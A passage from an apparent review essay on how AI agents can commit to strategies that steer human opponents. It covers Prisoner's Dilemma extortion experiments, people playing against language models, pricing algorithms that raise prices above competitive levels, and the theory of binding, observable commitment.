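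Their wording allows another explanation. "A fixed computer program" suggests a program that will not change, while "a fixed opponent" could just mean the same person throughout. People who heard the first phrase may have been just as annoyed by unfair treatment but seen no point in punishing a machine. Refusing to cooperate makes sense only if the agent might offer better terms, which is Press and Dyson's point about going to lunch. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a program that people believe can change.

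When people have hundreds of rounds and know they face a program, they therefore tend to move toward full cooperation, as the theory predicts, but they don't get all the way there. After 400 rounds, people still defected against the extortionate program about a quarter of the time, and each defection lowered their own long-run payoff.

Extortion between people also depends on what the victim can do about it. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to get more than an equal share from each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that players who could replace their partner earned 27.1 cents per round if they were extortionate and 22.1 if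 they weren't. The partners of extortionate players earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of the others. The power to replace a partner may have some of the same effect as a program's commitment, because a partner who resists risks losing their place in the game.

### Knowing that the opponent is a machine

If people care less about fairness towards a machine, they should be less inclined to punish it or to be kind to it. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, found signs that people are less kind to machines in an online experiment with 1,847 people. Each person played ten repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, and knew whether the opponent was a person, an algorithm that imitated people or an algorithm that maximised its own payoff. The chance of another round was 40%, 55% or 85%.

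The imitating algorithm copied its moves from people who had played against other people, so its play differed from theirs only by chance. People still cooperated with it less than with a person. At the two lower continuation probabilities, they cooperated in the first round 47% of the time against a person, 28% against the imitator and 9% against the maximiser. When the continuation probability was 85%, these rates were about 77%, 65% and 57%. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) likewise report that fairness, trust and cooperation fell in an online experiment when ChatGPT took over the decisions of a person's partner.

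The maximising algorithm shows what can go wrong when an agent optimises a rule without considering how the human will respond to it. Blonski and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning against the imitator, whose habits came from a fixed record. The algorithm remembered the first and latest rounds, so it was choosing among rules, but it looked for a best response to people's existing habits, as a follower does.

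At the two lower probabilities of continuing, the agent learned never to open with cooperation and earned about 46 per round from real people. But with these payoffs, cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat when the chance of another round is at least 37.5%. An agent committed to tit-for-tat could have earned 90 per round from people who knew its rule and responded optimally. They would have needed to know the rule in advance, because a game with a 40% chance of continuing lasts only 1.7 rounds on average.

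At 85%, the algorithm always opened with cooperation, and people took advantage of it. They averaged 87 per round, while the algorithm averaged 56, less than the imitator's 63. The training data came from people who believed they were playing against other people, and people who knew they faced an algorithm behaved differently.

This also helps reconcile the experiment with that of Wang and colleagues, in which knowing about the program made people cooperate more with extortion. Cooperating gave people a higher payoff in that experiment. Defecting gives a higher payoff against an algorithm that always defects, and lowers the payoff only a little against one that forgives a lot. In these cases, people seem to move closer to their own best response when they know they face a machine. The imitator fits this pattern less well, since people treated it differently from the humans whose moves it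 copied.

### Language models as opponents

Researchers wrote or trained the rules that the programs in these experiments followed. A language model doesn't come with a rule made for the game, so experimenters have to infer one from its moves. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had several models play ten-round games with a known end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round.

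With that study's payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 earned 90 points this way, while steady cooperation would have earned it 72. Unforgiving play scored higher because the opponent was a simple program that couldn't respond. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play against people. In one version, they asked it to predict the person's move before choosing its own. This increased joint cooperation, and more people believed they were playing against a human. The effect on cooperation is surprising if the model uses its prediction to pick the best action, because defecting scores higher in a single round whatever the prediction is. The benefit of predicting first is easier to explain in a coordination game, where the best action depends on what the other player will do.

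Newer models play a friendlier rule. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 180 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and 54 play against each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and the chance of another round was 80%. People knew when they were facing an AI. The model opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games, and tit-for-tat described its moves best among the six strategies that Anwar and Georgalos fitted.

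With these payoffs, cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat whenever the chance of another round is at least 35%. Always cooperating earns 150 points per game on average and always defecting earns 105, a difference of £3.60 at the experiment's exchange rate. Even so, people who couldn't chat with the model cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of them always defected. When cooperation broke down in these games, the human defected first in 99.6% of cases.

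Some of them learned. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. But seven games of about five rounds each give people far less experience than the 500 rounds that Wang and colleagues allowed. Also, a person who defects from the start never sees that tit-for-tat rewards steady cooperation.

A conversation before the first round of each game raised people's cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. The comparison with the silent games is imperfect because Anwar and Georgalos ran those in Birmingham and the games with AI chat in Lancaster. They expected no difference between the two groups of students, and a 35-point gap seems large for a change of city to explain. In the conversations, the model often stated a rule of reciprocity, so people didn't have to discover it themselves. The games with chat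 therefore don't show how quickly people can infer a rule without being told.

With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, although the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. So the reluctance to cooperate with machines that Blonski and colleagues found did not appear here. Anwar and Georgalos didn't have people play each other without chat, so the reluctance may still exist under that condition.

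The estimated strategies also differed. Against a person, the most common was tit-for-tat, at 40%. Against the model, tit-for-tat disappeared and 40% cooperated unconditionally, which is a best response to an opponent that plays tit-for-tat. These estimates are shaky because the two strategies produce the same moves until somebody defects. Only 16% of the rounds against the model came after a defection, so the data provide little evidence of what people would have done if the model had started to exploit them.

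*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports that language models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma detect a change in the other side's strategy within a few rounds and respond to it. Unlike the fixed programs, an extortionate language model would give a person who knows this a reason to refuse unfair terms, because the refusal might change them.

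## Pricing algorithms that answer a rival's price

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rule that makes cooperation the human's best response can benefit both players. Competing firms face a similar dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. But when firms cooperate, they charge a high price, and the customers who pay it aren't players in the game.

Suppose an agent sets the price for one firm and a human manager sets the price for its only rival. Each firm sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. Neither has any costs. If the agent charges $a$ and the human charges $h$, the human's profit is

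$$h\left(1 - h + \tfrac12 a\right).$$

The human's best response to a fixed $a$ is $h = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 a$, and the agent's best response has the same form. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 2/3 and each earns 4/9, or about 0.444.

If the agent commits to a price first, it should charge more than 2/3, because the human will then charge more too. Its best choice is 0.714, which the human answers with 0.679. The agent earns 0.446, barely an improvement, while the human undercuts it and earns 0.460.

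If the agent commits to matching the human's price, the human's profit becomes $h(1 - \tfrac12 h)$, which is highest at $h = 1$. Both firms then earn 0.5, as they would if one owner set both prices to maximise total profit. A small price cut would win the human extra sales if the agent's price stayed the same, but the agent's matching cut takes some of those sales away. The leverage term, with a slope of 1, accounts for this loss.

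An agent can also raise prices just by reacting quickly. If it always charges its best response to the human's current price, the human in effect leads and charges 0.714.

| What the agent does | Agent's price | Human's price | Agent's profit | Human's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at the same time | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Commits to a price | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.850 |
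| Replies with its best response | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.850 |
| Commits to matching | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Customers' surplus is what the goods are worth to customers minus what they pay. Matching lowers it by 0.389 and raises the two firms' combined profit by 0.111, so customers lose 3.5 times as much as the firms gain. Some of the customers' loss goes to the firms as higher prices, and the rest comes from purchases customers no longer make.

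Unlike people facing an extortionate program, the human manager has no motive to punish the agent, because the matching rule raises the manager's profit too. Customers have a reason to object, but they can only respond by buying less.

### A firm that reacts faster

The matching rule works only if it binds the agent, because once the human charges 1, the agent could earn 0.5625 by charging 0.75. Brown and MacKay (2019) point out this incentive to undercut in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* and study what happens when the agent's commitment is weaker.

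They argue that pricing software gives a firm two advantages over a person. It can change prices more often, and it applies a formula that the firm itself revises only occasionally, which commits the firm to that formula in the meantime. In the basic model, the slower firm sets a price for a whole period. The faster firm sets its price at the same moment but can change it partway through. If the human runs the slower firm, they maximise

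$$(1-\alpha)\,u_H(h, a) + \alpha\, u_H(h, R(h)),$$

where $R(h)$ is the agent's best response and $\alpha$ is the weight on the part of the period after the agent has reacted. With $\alpha = 0$, the result is the first row of the table, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the third. Values in between give prices in between.

Prices rise without any agreement because the human expects the agent to answer a price cut with its own. A cut therefore wins the human fewer customers, so the human charges more. The agent's best price rises with the human's, so it also charges more, though less than the human. In price competition the follower gains more than the leader, whereas the fast machine in Chasnov and colleagues' first experiment gained nothing by following.

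Brown and MacKay also let the faster firm, here the AI agent, commit to any formula for the rest of the period. The human sets a price at the same moment as the agent chooses its formula, so the formula can't influence that price. The agent therefore still can't do better than its ordinary best response. In this version, it gains from its speed but not from choosing among rules.

Both firms prefer that one of them be able to change its prices faster than the other. In one of Brown and MacKay's examples, the faster firm earns 21% more than it would if both were equally fast, and the slower firm earns 8% more. Two equally fast firms that simply set prices would return to the Nash equilibrium, so one of them would be willing to pay to become slower.

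### What the retail data show

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They labelled the retailers A to E without revealing which was which. A and B could change prices within an hour, C changed them once a day, and D and E did so once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A made about 0.8 more price changes on that product than it otherwise would have (a 13% increase), and B made 0.3 more (a 34% increase). The comparison uses weeks in which D could have changed the price but didn't, which makes it less likely that all three retailers were responding to the same news.

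Faster retailers also charged less for identical products. Compared with A, prices were about 7% higher at B, 10% higher at C, 28% higher at D and 33% higher at E. The theory predicts this order, but customers of the slower retailers might also be less sensitive to price.

To separate the two explanations, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the retailers' relative prices and market shares, using Google searches as a substitute for sales data. They then calculated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. By this estimate, the differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4.1%. If the same effects held across the retailers' online personal care sales, which are about $6 billion a year, customers would lose about $300 million of that surplus each year.

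These figures come from a model that assumes faster retailers respond strategically, so they don't test that assumption. In the model, demand explains the largest price gaps. Under simultaneous pricing, D would still charge about 32% more than A, compared with 28% in the fitted model. Speed explains most of the smaller gap between A and B, which would shrink from about 8% to 2%.

### A rule that outlasts one price change

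*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models an agent that keeps its rule for many periods, so the rule is already in place when the human chooses a price. The human knows the rule and maximises profit in the current period only. This assumption rules out ordinary collusion, in which each firm gives up profit now for profit later.

The agent picks a target price for each firm. It charges its own target if the human charges theirs, and otherwise charges its best response to the human's price. If demand is as above, the agent reacts instantly and its rule is permanent, its most profitable targets are about 0.97 for itself and 1.06 for the human. The human earns 0.446, exactly what they would earn from their best deviation, and the agent earns 0.546. Customers' surplus falls to 0.490, slightly less than if the two firms had formed a cartel.

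The agent could take even more by threatening a harsher punishment. If it threatened to give its product away, the human's security level would be only 0.25. Brown and MacKay use the milder punishment because a firm would choose it anyway in its short-run interest, a common assumption in research on collusion.

Their own example uses a slightly different demand function, and shows why speed and lasting commitment are worth more together than separately.

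| The agent's advantages | Agent's profit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Lasting commitment only | 0.76 |
| Instant reaction only | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.21 |
| For comparison: its share under a cartel | 1.00 |

An agent that can't react quickly can commit only to a price. If it can react but its commitment doesn't last, it can't credibly promise not to undercut a human who charges the target price. With full commitment, the agent earns more than its cartel share once it can respond for roughly half of each period.

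The rule can affect a human rival who doesn't know about it. In an extension, the rival sees only its own prices and profits and gradually moves towards whatever earns more, much as Chasnov and colleagues' subjects did by watching a cost bar. A straight-line rule still raises prices, because the rival's demand appears less sensitive to its own price than it would if the competitor's price were fixed. In the abstract of a later version, Brown and MacKay report simulations in which a rival quickly reaches the coercive outcome, but that rival is a learning rule rather than a person.

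Evidence from gasoline markets supports parts of the theory. Brown and MacKay cite Byrne and colleagues (2025), who studied a retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and answer rivals' prices. They found that unequal pricing speeds raise prices. Assad and colleagues also linked pricing algorithms to higher prices at German gas stations. But in markets with two stations, they found this effect only when both had adopted the technology, as Brown and MacKay noted of an earlier version of the study. This pattern fits collusion, or both firms using rules, better than one firm coercing another.

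### High prices without a threat

Economists have usually assumed that prices stay above the competitive level either because firms fear punishment for cutting them or because firms fail to maximise their own profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which neither reason seems to apply.

An AI agent and a human sell the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. If they set prices simultaneously, competition drives the price almost to zero. Suppose instead that the agent first commits to a learning algorithm with a no-regret guarantee. Over a long game, the algorithm's average profit is then at least about as high as it could have earned by charging any single price throughout. The algorithm is designed to find a good price given what the human has been charging, not to influence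 what the human charges.

The human then picks a way of pricing, which can be as simple as drawing a price from the same distribution every round. For example, suppose the human charges at least $x$ with probability $c/x$, for every price $x$ between some number $c$ and 1. An agent that charges just under $x$ makes the sale with that probability and earns about $c$ on average, whichever $x$ it picks. A slight change in the probabilities can make a price just under 1 the agent's best choice.

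Once the agent has learned to charge that price, the human makes the sale whenever their own price is lower. The human's average profit is therefore

$$\int_c^1 x\cdot\frac{c}{x^2}\,dx = c\,\ln\frac1c,$$

which is highest when $c = 1/e$. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence that prices reach at least this fraction of the monopoly price, though the fractions they prove are smaller. The human doesn't have to find the best distribution. Prices end up well above the competitive level as long as the human earns at least what random pricing would earn, and the agent shares in the gains.

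Whether this involves a threat depends partly on how "threat" is defined. Of the two sellers, only the agent reacts to what the other charges. If the human charged low prices every round, the agent would learn to undercut them, and the human would earn very little. High prices are profitable for the human because the agent will follow them upwards, as in Brown and MacKay's model of a fast follower. But nobody designed this reaction as a punishment, and an inspector who read either seller's code would find nothing suspicious.

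The result depends on which algorithms the two sellers use. In the same market, prices fall to the competitive level if both use certain common no-regret algorithms. The theory also assumes that total demand never falls as prices rise, which makes high prices more attractive than they would be in most markets.

### People and algorithms in the same market

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) tested whether an algorithm raises prices when it competes with people. Their 309 participants played in three-firm markets where each firm chose a high or a low price. Each firm earned 800 points if all three chose high and 480 if all three chose low. A firm that chose low while both rivals chose high earned 1,440, and a firm that chose high while any rival chose low earned nothing.

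In half the sessions, an algorithm made one firm's decisions, and a passive participant received that firm's profit. The algorithm used a three-player version of tit-for-tat. It chose the high price in the first round, then chose it in each later round with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals who had chosen the high price in the previous round. Nobody told participants the rule. Some knew whether their market included an algorithm, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance it did.

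Each participant played three games of 20 to 24 rounds. In the middle rounds of the last game, firms chose the high price this often, counting the algorithm's own choices:

| | Participants knew | Participants were unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 22% |
| Two people and an algorithm | 38% | 51% |

The algorithm had a significant effect when participants were unsure whether their market included one, but not when they knew. Afterwards, the unsure participants estimated how likely it was that their market had included an algorithm. Their average estimate was 58% in markets without one and 46% in markets with one. Normann and Sternberg suggest that people associated cooperation with humans.

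The firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals, so a firm choosing a rule for its own profit would prefer that a rival adopt this one. If one rival undercut the other, the algorithm still chose the high price half the time in the next round, and its firm then sold nothing if either rival chose the low price. This forgiveness also made undercutting slightly more attractive than it would be against a third player who never forgave. Prices therefore probably rose more because the algorithm reliably opened with the high price and resumed cooperation than because rivals feared punishment.

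In earlier experiments by Deck and Wilson, which Brown and MacKay cite, subjects who used automated price matching earned more than those who set prices by hand.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Werner (2025) compared people with self-learning algorithms in the same simulated markets. With two firms, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. In Normann and Sternberg's three-firm markets, a single algorithm was enough to weaken competition.

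*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let people decide whether to use an algorithm that, when playing against itself, colludes more than humans do. In one version participants could hand over pricing completely, and in another they could override the algorithm's recommendations. They delegated between 45% and 86% of the time, and more often when they could override it. Prices in both versions were lower than when two people competed without the algorithm. The freedom to override removes the agent's commitment, but that can't fully explain the lower prices, because they also occurred when participants delegated completely.

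### One-sided rules and competition law

Competition authorities can act against firms that agree on how to use their algorithms. Normann and Sternberg cite a cartel of poster sellers that authorities in the United States and Britain pursued in 2015 and 2016. A firm that adopts a matching rule by itself has made no such agreement, and according to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, to require an express one.

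Similar prices aren't illegal in themselves, but *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains that American courts also look for "plus factors", such as firms acting against their own interests. An agent that matches a price of 1 when it could earn more by charging 0.75 might appear to act against its own interests, even though it independently committed to matching in order to profit. An agent that always charges its best response wouldn't raise this suspicion, but it also makes customers pay more.

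The US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Amazon includes allegations about one-sided price reactions. According to Brown and MacKay, the Commission asserts that Amazon automatically responds to other online retailers' price changes, and notes Amazon's estimate that it can detect price changes for thousands of popular products within hours. Brown and MacKay cite the case as evidence of a speed advantage, but that doesn't establish that reacting quickly is unlawful.

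In a letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown argued that algorithms can raise prices by changing how firms compete. Their research suggests that looking only for collusion would miss this effect. In their model, giving firms equal pricing speeds would restore the Nash equilibrium if firms only set prices, but not if they can also commit to formulas that depend on each other's prices.

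Other economists have proposed judging an algorithm by its own record, using a stricter version of the no-regret test. If both sellers pass, prices approach the competitive level. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that an agent can pass the test and still charge high prices against a human who keeps drawing prices from the right distribution. Approving one firm's algorithm therefore wouldn't protect that firm's customers.

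## What makes a rule binding and known to the human

A matching rule raises prices only if the agent refrains from undercutting its rival and the rival expects this. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace these two separate conditions to Schelling, who required a commitment to be irreversible and the other player to receive reliable word of it. A program that cannot depart from a secret rule is bound by it, but the human can respond only to a guess about the rule. If the agent announces a rule that it can drop at will, the human knows the rule but has little reason to believe the agent will follow it.

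### What holds the agent to its rule

The simplest way to bind an agent is to give it fixed code. A program written to answer Left with Down in the Up-Down game will do so even though Up would give it a higher payoff. But the code doesn't bind the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. The operator collects the agent's payoffs, so they have a reason to make it answer with Up instead. They can retrain the agent between games or override it during one.

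A rule that leaves the human a smaller payoff needs a firmer commitment. Under its most profitable rule in the Up-Down game, the agent always plays Down against Left and plays Up against Right 99% of the time. Suppose that with probability $w$ the operator overrides the rule and plays Up, which always pays the most. The human then gets $w$ from Left and $0.01(1-w)$ from Right, so even a 1% chance of an override makes Left the better choice. If the agent instead plays Up against Right only half the time, the human gets $0.5(1-w)$ from Right, and the rule works until $w$ reaches one third. The matching rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma works until $w$ reaches two thirds.

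Publishing the code lets the human check the rule and prevents the operator from misdescribing that code, but the operator could still run a different program or replace the program after the human has read it. Reading code also takes effort. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A human who is already sure what the code does has no reason to spend effort reading it, and an operator who knows this has no reason to keep to the rule. However, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose the precision of a costly signal, and finds an equilibrium with randomised choices that preserves the full value of commitment.

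A contract sets a penalty for breaking the rule, and it can also penalize the operator for retraining or overriding the agent. Under the matching rule, the agent gains 2 by defecting against a human who has cooperated. A penalty above 2 deters this if a court detects every breach, but the penalty must exceed 4 if the court detects only half. Breaches of the extortionate rule are harder to prove because an agent that follows it returns cooperation only 34% of the time. Such an agent has about a 1 in 28 chance of defecting throughout a given run of eight rounds.

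Contracts are also poorly suited to punishments that hurt both sides. Suppose the human plays Left and the contract obliges the agent to answer with Down. That gives the agent 1 and the human 0, while Up would give the agent 2 and the human 1. Both would then prefer to cancel the contract, which they can usually do by agreement. To prevent this, the agent could owe the penalty for breach to an outsider who has no reason to waive it. The promise in the matching rule doesn't have this problem, because a human who has already cooperated would lose by releasing the agent from it.

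### Reputation

An agent that plays against many people can lose more in later games by breaking its rule than it gains now. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the one action it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the long-lived player's minimum payoff across all Nash equilibria is at least an amount that approaches its payoff from that commitment as it becomes more patient.

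In the Up-Down game with simultaneous moves, that action is Down. Suppose people initially think there is a 1% chance that the agent is locked in, meaning it is a program that can only play Down. A human picks Left only if they think the agent is at most 50% likely to play Down. If the agent then plays Down, the probability that it is locked in at least doubles by Bayes' rule, because a locked-in program was certain to play Down.

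Six doublings take the probability from 1% to 64%. Every later human thinks Down is more likely than not and picks Right. An agent that always plays Down therefore meets at most six people who pick Left, and it gets 1 from each of them and 3 from everyone else. An agent that isn't committed to Down can copy this behaviour, so it gets at least as much in any equilibrium. If it values each round at 99% of the previous one, its weighted average payoff is at least 2.88, even if all six come first.

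People can more easily believe that a program is locked into an action than that a person is, so the small initial probability is plausible for an AI agent. The other assumptions are harder to meet. An operator who plans to shut the agent down soon has little to gain from protecting its reputation. People who deal with an agent privately usually can't see how it treated others. If the operator might have retrained the agent, its past play is weaker evidence of how it will play now. Doubts can then return after the sixth person, and the agent has to keep rebuilding its reputation.

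Fudenberg and Levine add that the result changes when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can then produce the same observations. Suppose the human moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and people think there is a 1% chance that the agent follows the matching rule and expect it to defect otherwise. The human's expected payoff is 0.03 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the human defects. The agent defects in reply, as it would under either rule, so the next human learns nothing about which rule it follows. The agent can't show that it would return cooperation until somebody cooperates, however patient it is.

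A similar problem arises when the agent faces one person for many rounds. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) point out that an agent can find it hard to demonstrate a rule of rewards and punishments, such as tit-for-tat, without sometimes carrying them out. A human who cooperates in every round can't tell tit-for-tat from "always cooperate". When both players see each other's actions perfectly, the earlier results that Celentani and colleagues discuss guarantee the agent no more in the Prisoner's Dilemma than it could secure anyway.

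Mistakes can solve this problem. Celentani and colleagues assume the agent sees only an imperfect signal of what the human meant to do, and any action by the human can produce any signal. Every punishment therefore happens occasionally, so the human eventually learns how the agent responds to everything. They also assume the human assigns some probability to every deterministic rule with limited memory.

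In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. If each intended move goes wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the human is patient but the agent is even more patient, the agent gets close to $\tfrac32 - 2\varepsilon$ in every Nash equilibrium. It can get this if the human always cooperates while the agent alternates between cooperating and defecting. This is extortion again, since the human gets hardly more than their security level. The agent has to be more patient when mistakes are rarer.

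### A commitment seen through noise

Mistakes about the human's action can help the agent demonstrate its rule, but the agent's commitment can be undermined if the human misperceives what the agent did. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in observing the leader's action eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the agent in the Up-Down game moves first, and the human receives a report of its action that is correct 99% of the time. There is no equilibrium in which the agent always plays Down. A human who knew the agent always played Down would treat any report of Up as an error and pick Right regardless of the report. The agent could then play Up and get 4 instead of 3. The only equilibrium without randomisation is therefore Up and Left, the same as in simultaneous play, and the agent gets 2.

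Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They show that Bagwell's game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the Stackelberg equilibrium when the noise is small. In that equilibrium of the Up-Down game, the agent plays Down 99% of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be true or false, so it leaves the human indifferent. If the human picks Right with probability 24/49 after a report of Up, and always after a report of Down, the agent is indifferent too. The agent gets 2.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

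Huck and Müller tested the two predictions by having pairs of people play a game with the same structure as the Up-Down game. The leader's payoffs were 1.6 times the agent's, and the follower had the same best responses as the human. Twenty pairs played at each level of accuracy, and everyone changed partners after each of five rounds.

| Accuracy of the report | Leaders who played the equivalent of Down, round 1 | Round 5 |
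|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

When observation was 90% accurate, play in the first round somewhat resembled Bagwell's prediction, but leaders moved away from it as they gained experience. The journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four variants of the game and also reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

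Followers trusted the reports more than the randomised equilibrium requires. At 90% accuracy, they would pick the equivalent of Right after 37.5% of the reports of Up in that equilibrium, but they did so after only 7 of 48, or about 15%. Their trust made commitment worthwhile, because if the human always believes a report that is 90% accurate, the agent gets 2.8 on average from Down and 2.2 from Up.

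Bagwell's argument also depends on the agent making a fresh choice that the human sees only once. If the agent keeps the same action for nine rounds and each report is 90% accurate, the chance that most of the reports are wrong is less than one in a thousand. The human may not need reports at all, because the agent's rule also affects the human's own payoffs. Chasnov and colleagues' subjects saw only their own payoffs.

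### Learning a rule by playing against it

People can learn only the parts of a rule that their own actions trigger. A straight-line rule has the same slope everywhere, so people can infer how the agent would respond to a large move from its response to a small one. In a game with separate actions, they may be unable to infer anything about the response to one action from the response to another.

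Suppose the agent answers Left with Down and answers Right with Up half the time. A human who always picks Right averages 0.5 per round and never sees the threat carried out. Trying Left once lowers their payoff by 0.5 on average if the threat is real. If it is a bluff and the agent would always answer Left with Up, switching to Left raises their average payoff by 0.5 in every remaining round. With 20 rounds left, trying Left is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of a bluff is above 1 in 21. An agent that makes threats in a long game should therefore expect people to test them early, and each test lowers its payoff for that round from 3.5 to 1.

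A rule can also be too complicated to learn from experience. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had students play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs, each of which followed a fixed pattern in 90% of rounds. Students knew they would face the same opponent throughout, but nobody told them what it was. Random play wins a third of rounds, and someone who knew the pattern could win about 90% of them.

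| What the program's next move depended on | Share of rounds people won |
|---|---|
| One player's previous move | 59–67% |
| Its own previous move and whether it had won, lost or tied | 40–41% |
| The same, plus its move in the round before that | 34% |

People exploited the simplest patterns for most of the game. Against the two programs in the middle row, they gained an advantage only in the last hundred rounds, and mainly after ties. They never did reliably better than chance against the most complicated program. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) summarise this line of work in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, writing that advantages typically took tens of rounds to appear.

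One of the simplest programs copied the human's previous move, as tit-for-tat does. The extortionate rules that Press and Dyson found depend on both players' previous moves and randomise, so they are more like the patterns that people learned slowly. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that cooperation with extortion was still rising after hundreds of rounds. The comparison is limited because people in the Prisoner's Dilemma only have to notice that cooperating earns them more in the long run, not identify the rule. But they also have less reason to look for a pattern than people playing rock-paper-scissors, where finding one is the whole task.

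An agent that keeps learning is harder to predict, because its responses change as the human plays. Arai and colleagues had people play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that updated its predictions after every round. On average, people lost about 15 more rounds than they won. This average covers the 298 of 1,370 volunteers who remained after the researchers removed those who didn't finish or seemed inattentive.

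### Commitments for people who make mistakes

Designers of security patrols face this problem when they choose how often to guard each target. Bulinski and colleagues list systems that have helped make decisions at Los Angeles airport, schedule air marshals, plan US Coast Guard patrols and protect wildlife. An attacker who watches for a few days can only roughly estimate the probabilities, and the error is enough to undermine a mixture that relies on the attacker being indifferent between targets.

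Pita and colleagues (2010) allowed for two kinds of human error. They assumed that people with few observations estimate the probabilities as closer to equal than they are. They also included the kind of safety margin that Bulinski and colleagues recommend, in case a person chooses an option that is only close to the best.

In the Up-Down game with a margin of 0.15, the agent can play Up just under 42.5% of the time and get about 3.42 if the human knows the probabilities. If the human's estimate instead lies halfway between the true probabilities and equal ones, Right's advantage seems half as large as it is. The agent then has to lower the probability of Up to just under 35%, and it gets about 3.35.

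Yang and colleagues (2011) used a model called quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If the agent plays Up with probability $p$, Right pays the human $1-2p$ more than Left, and the human picks Right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(1-2p)}}.$$

The human makes fewer mistakes when $\lambda$ is higher. With $\lambda = 5$, the human picks the better option 73% of the time when its payoff is 0.2 higher, and 99% of the time when its payoff is 1 higher. At this $\lambda$, the agent does best by playing Up about 21% of the time, for a payoff of 3.11. Playing Up 49% of the time, which is nearly optimal against a perfect optimiser, would give the agent only 2.54.

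### Steering a learner with unknown payoffs

These calculations assume that the agent knows the human's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, ask whether the agent can do as well without knowing them. Their agent plays many rounds against a human who uses a no-regret algorithm, and both players move at the same time in each round. The agent can choose a new mixture each round and sees the human's mixture afterwards. It aims for an average payoff close to what it would get by committing to the best mixture.

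Zhang and colleagues prove that no method achieves this against every no-regret algorithm. Their proof uses two possible humans. The payoffs below use 0.1 for one small number in their example. The first payoff in each pair is for when the human plays Left, and the second is for when they play Right.

| Agent's action | Agent's payoffs | First human's payoffs | Second human's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
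| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

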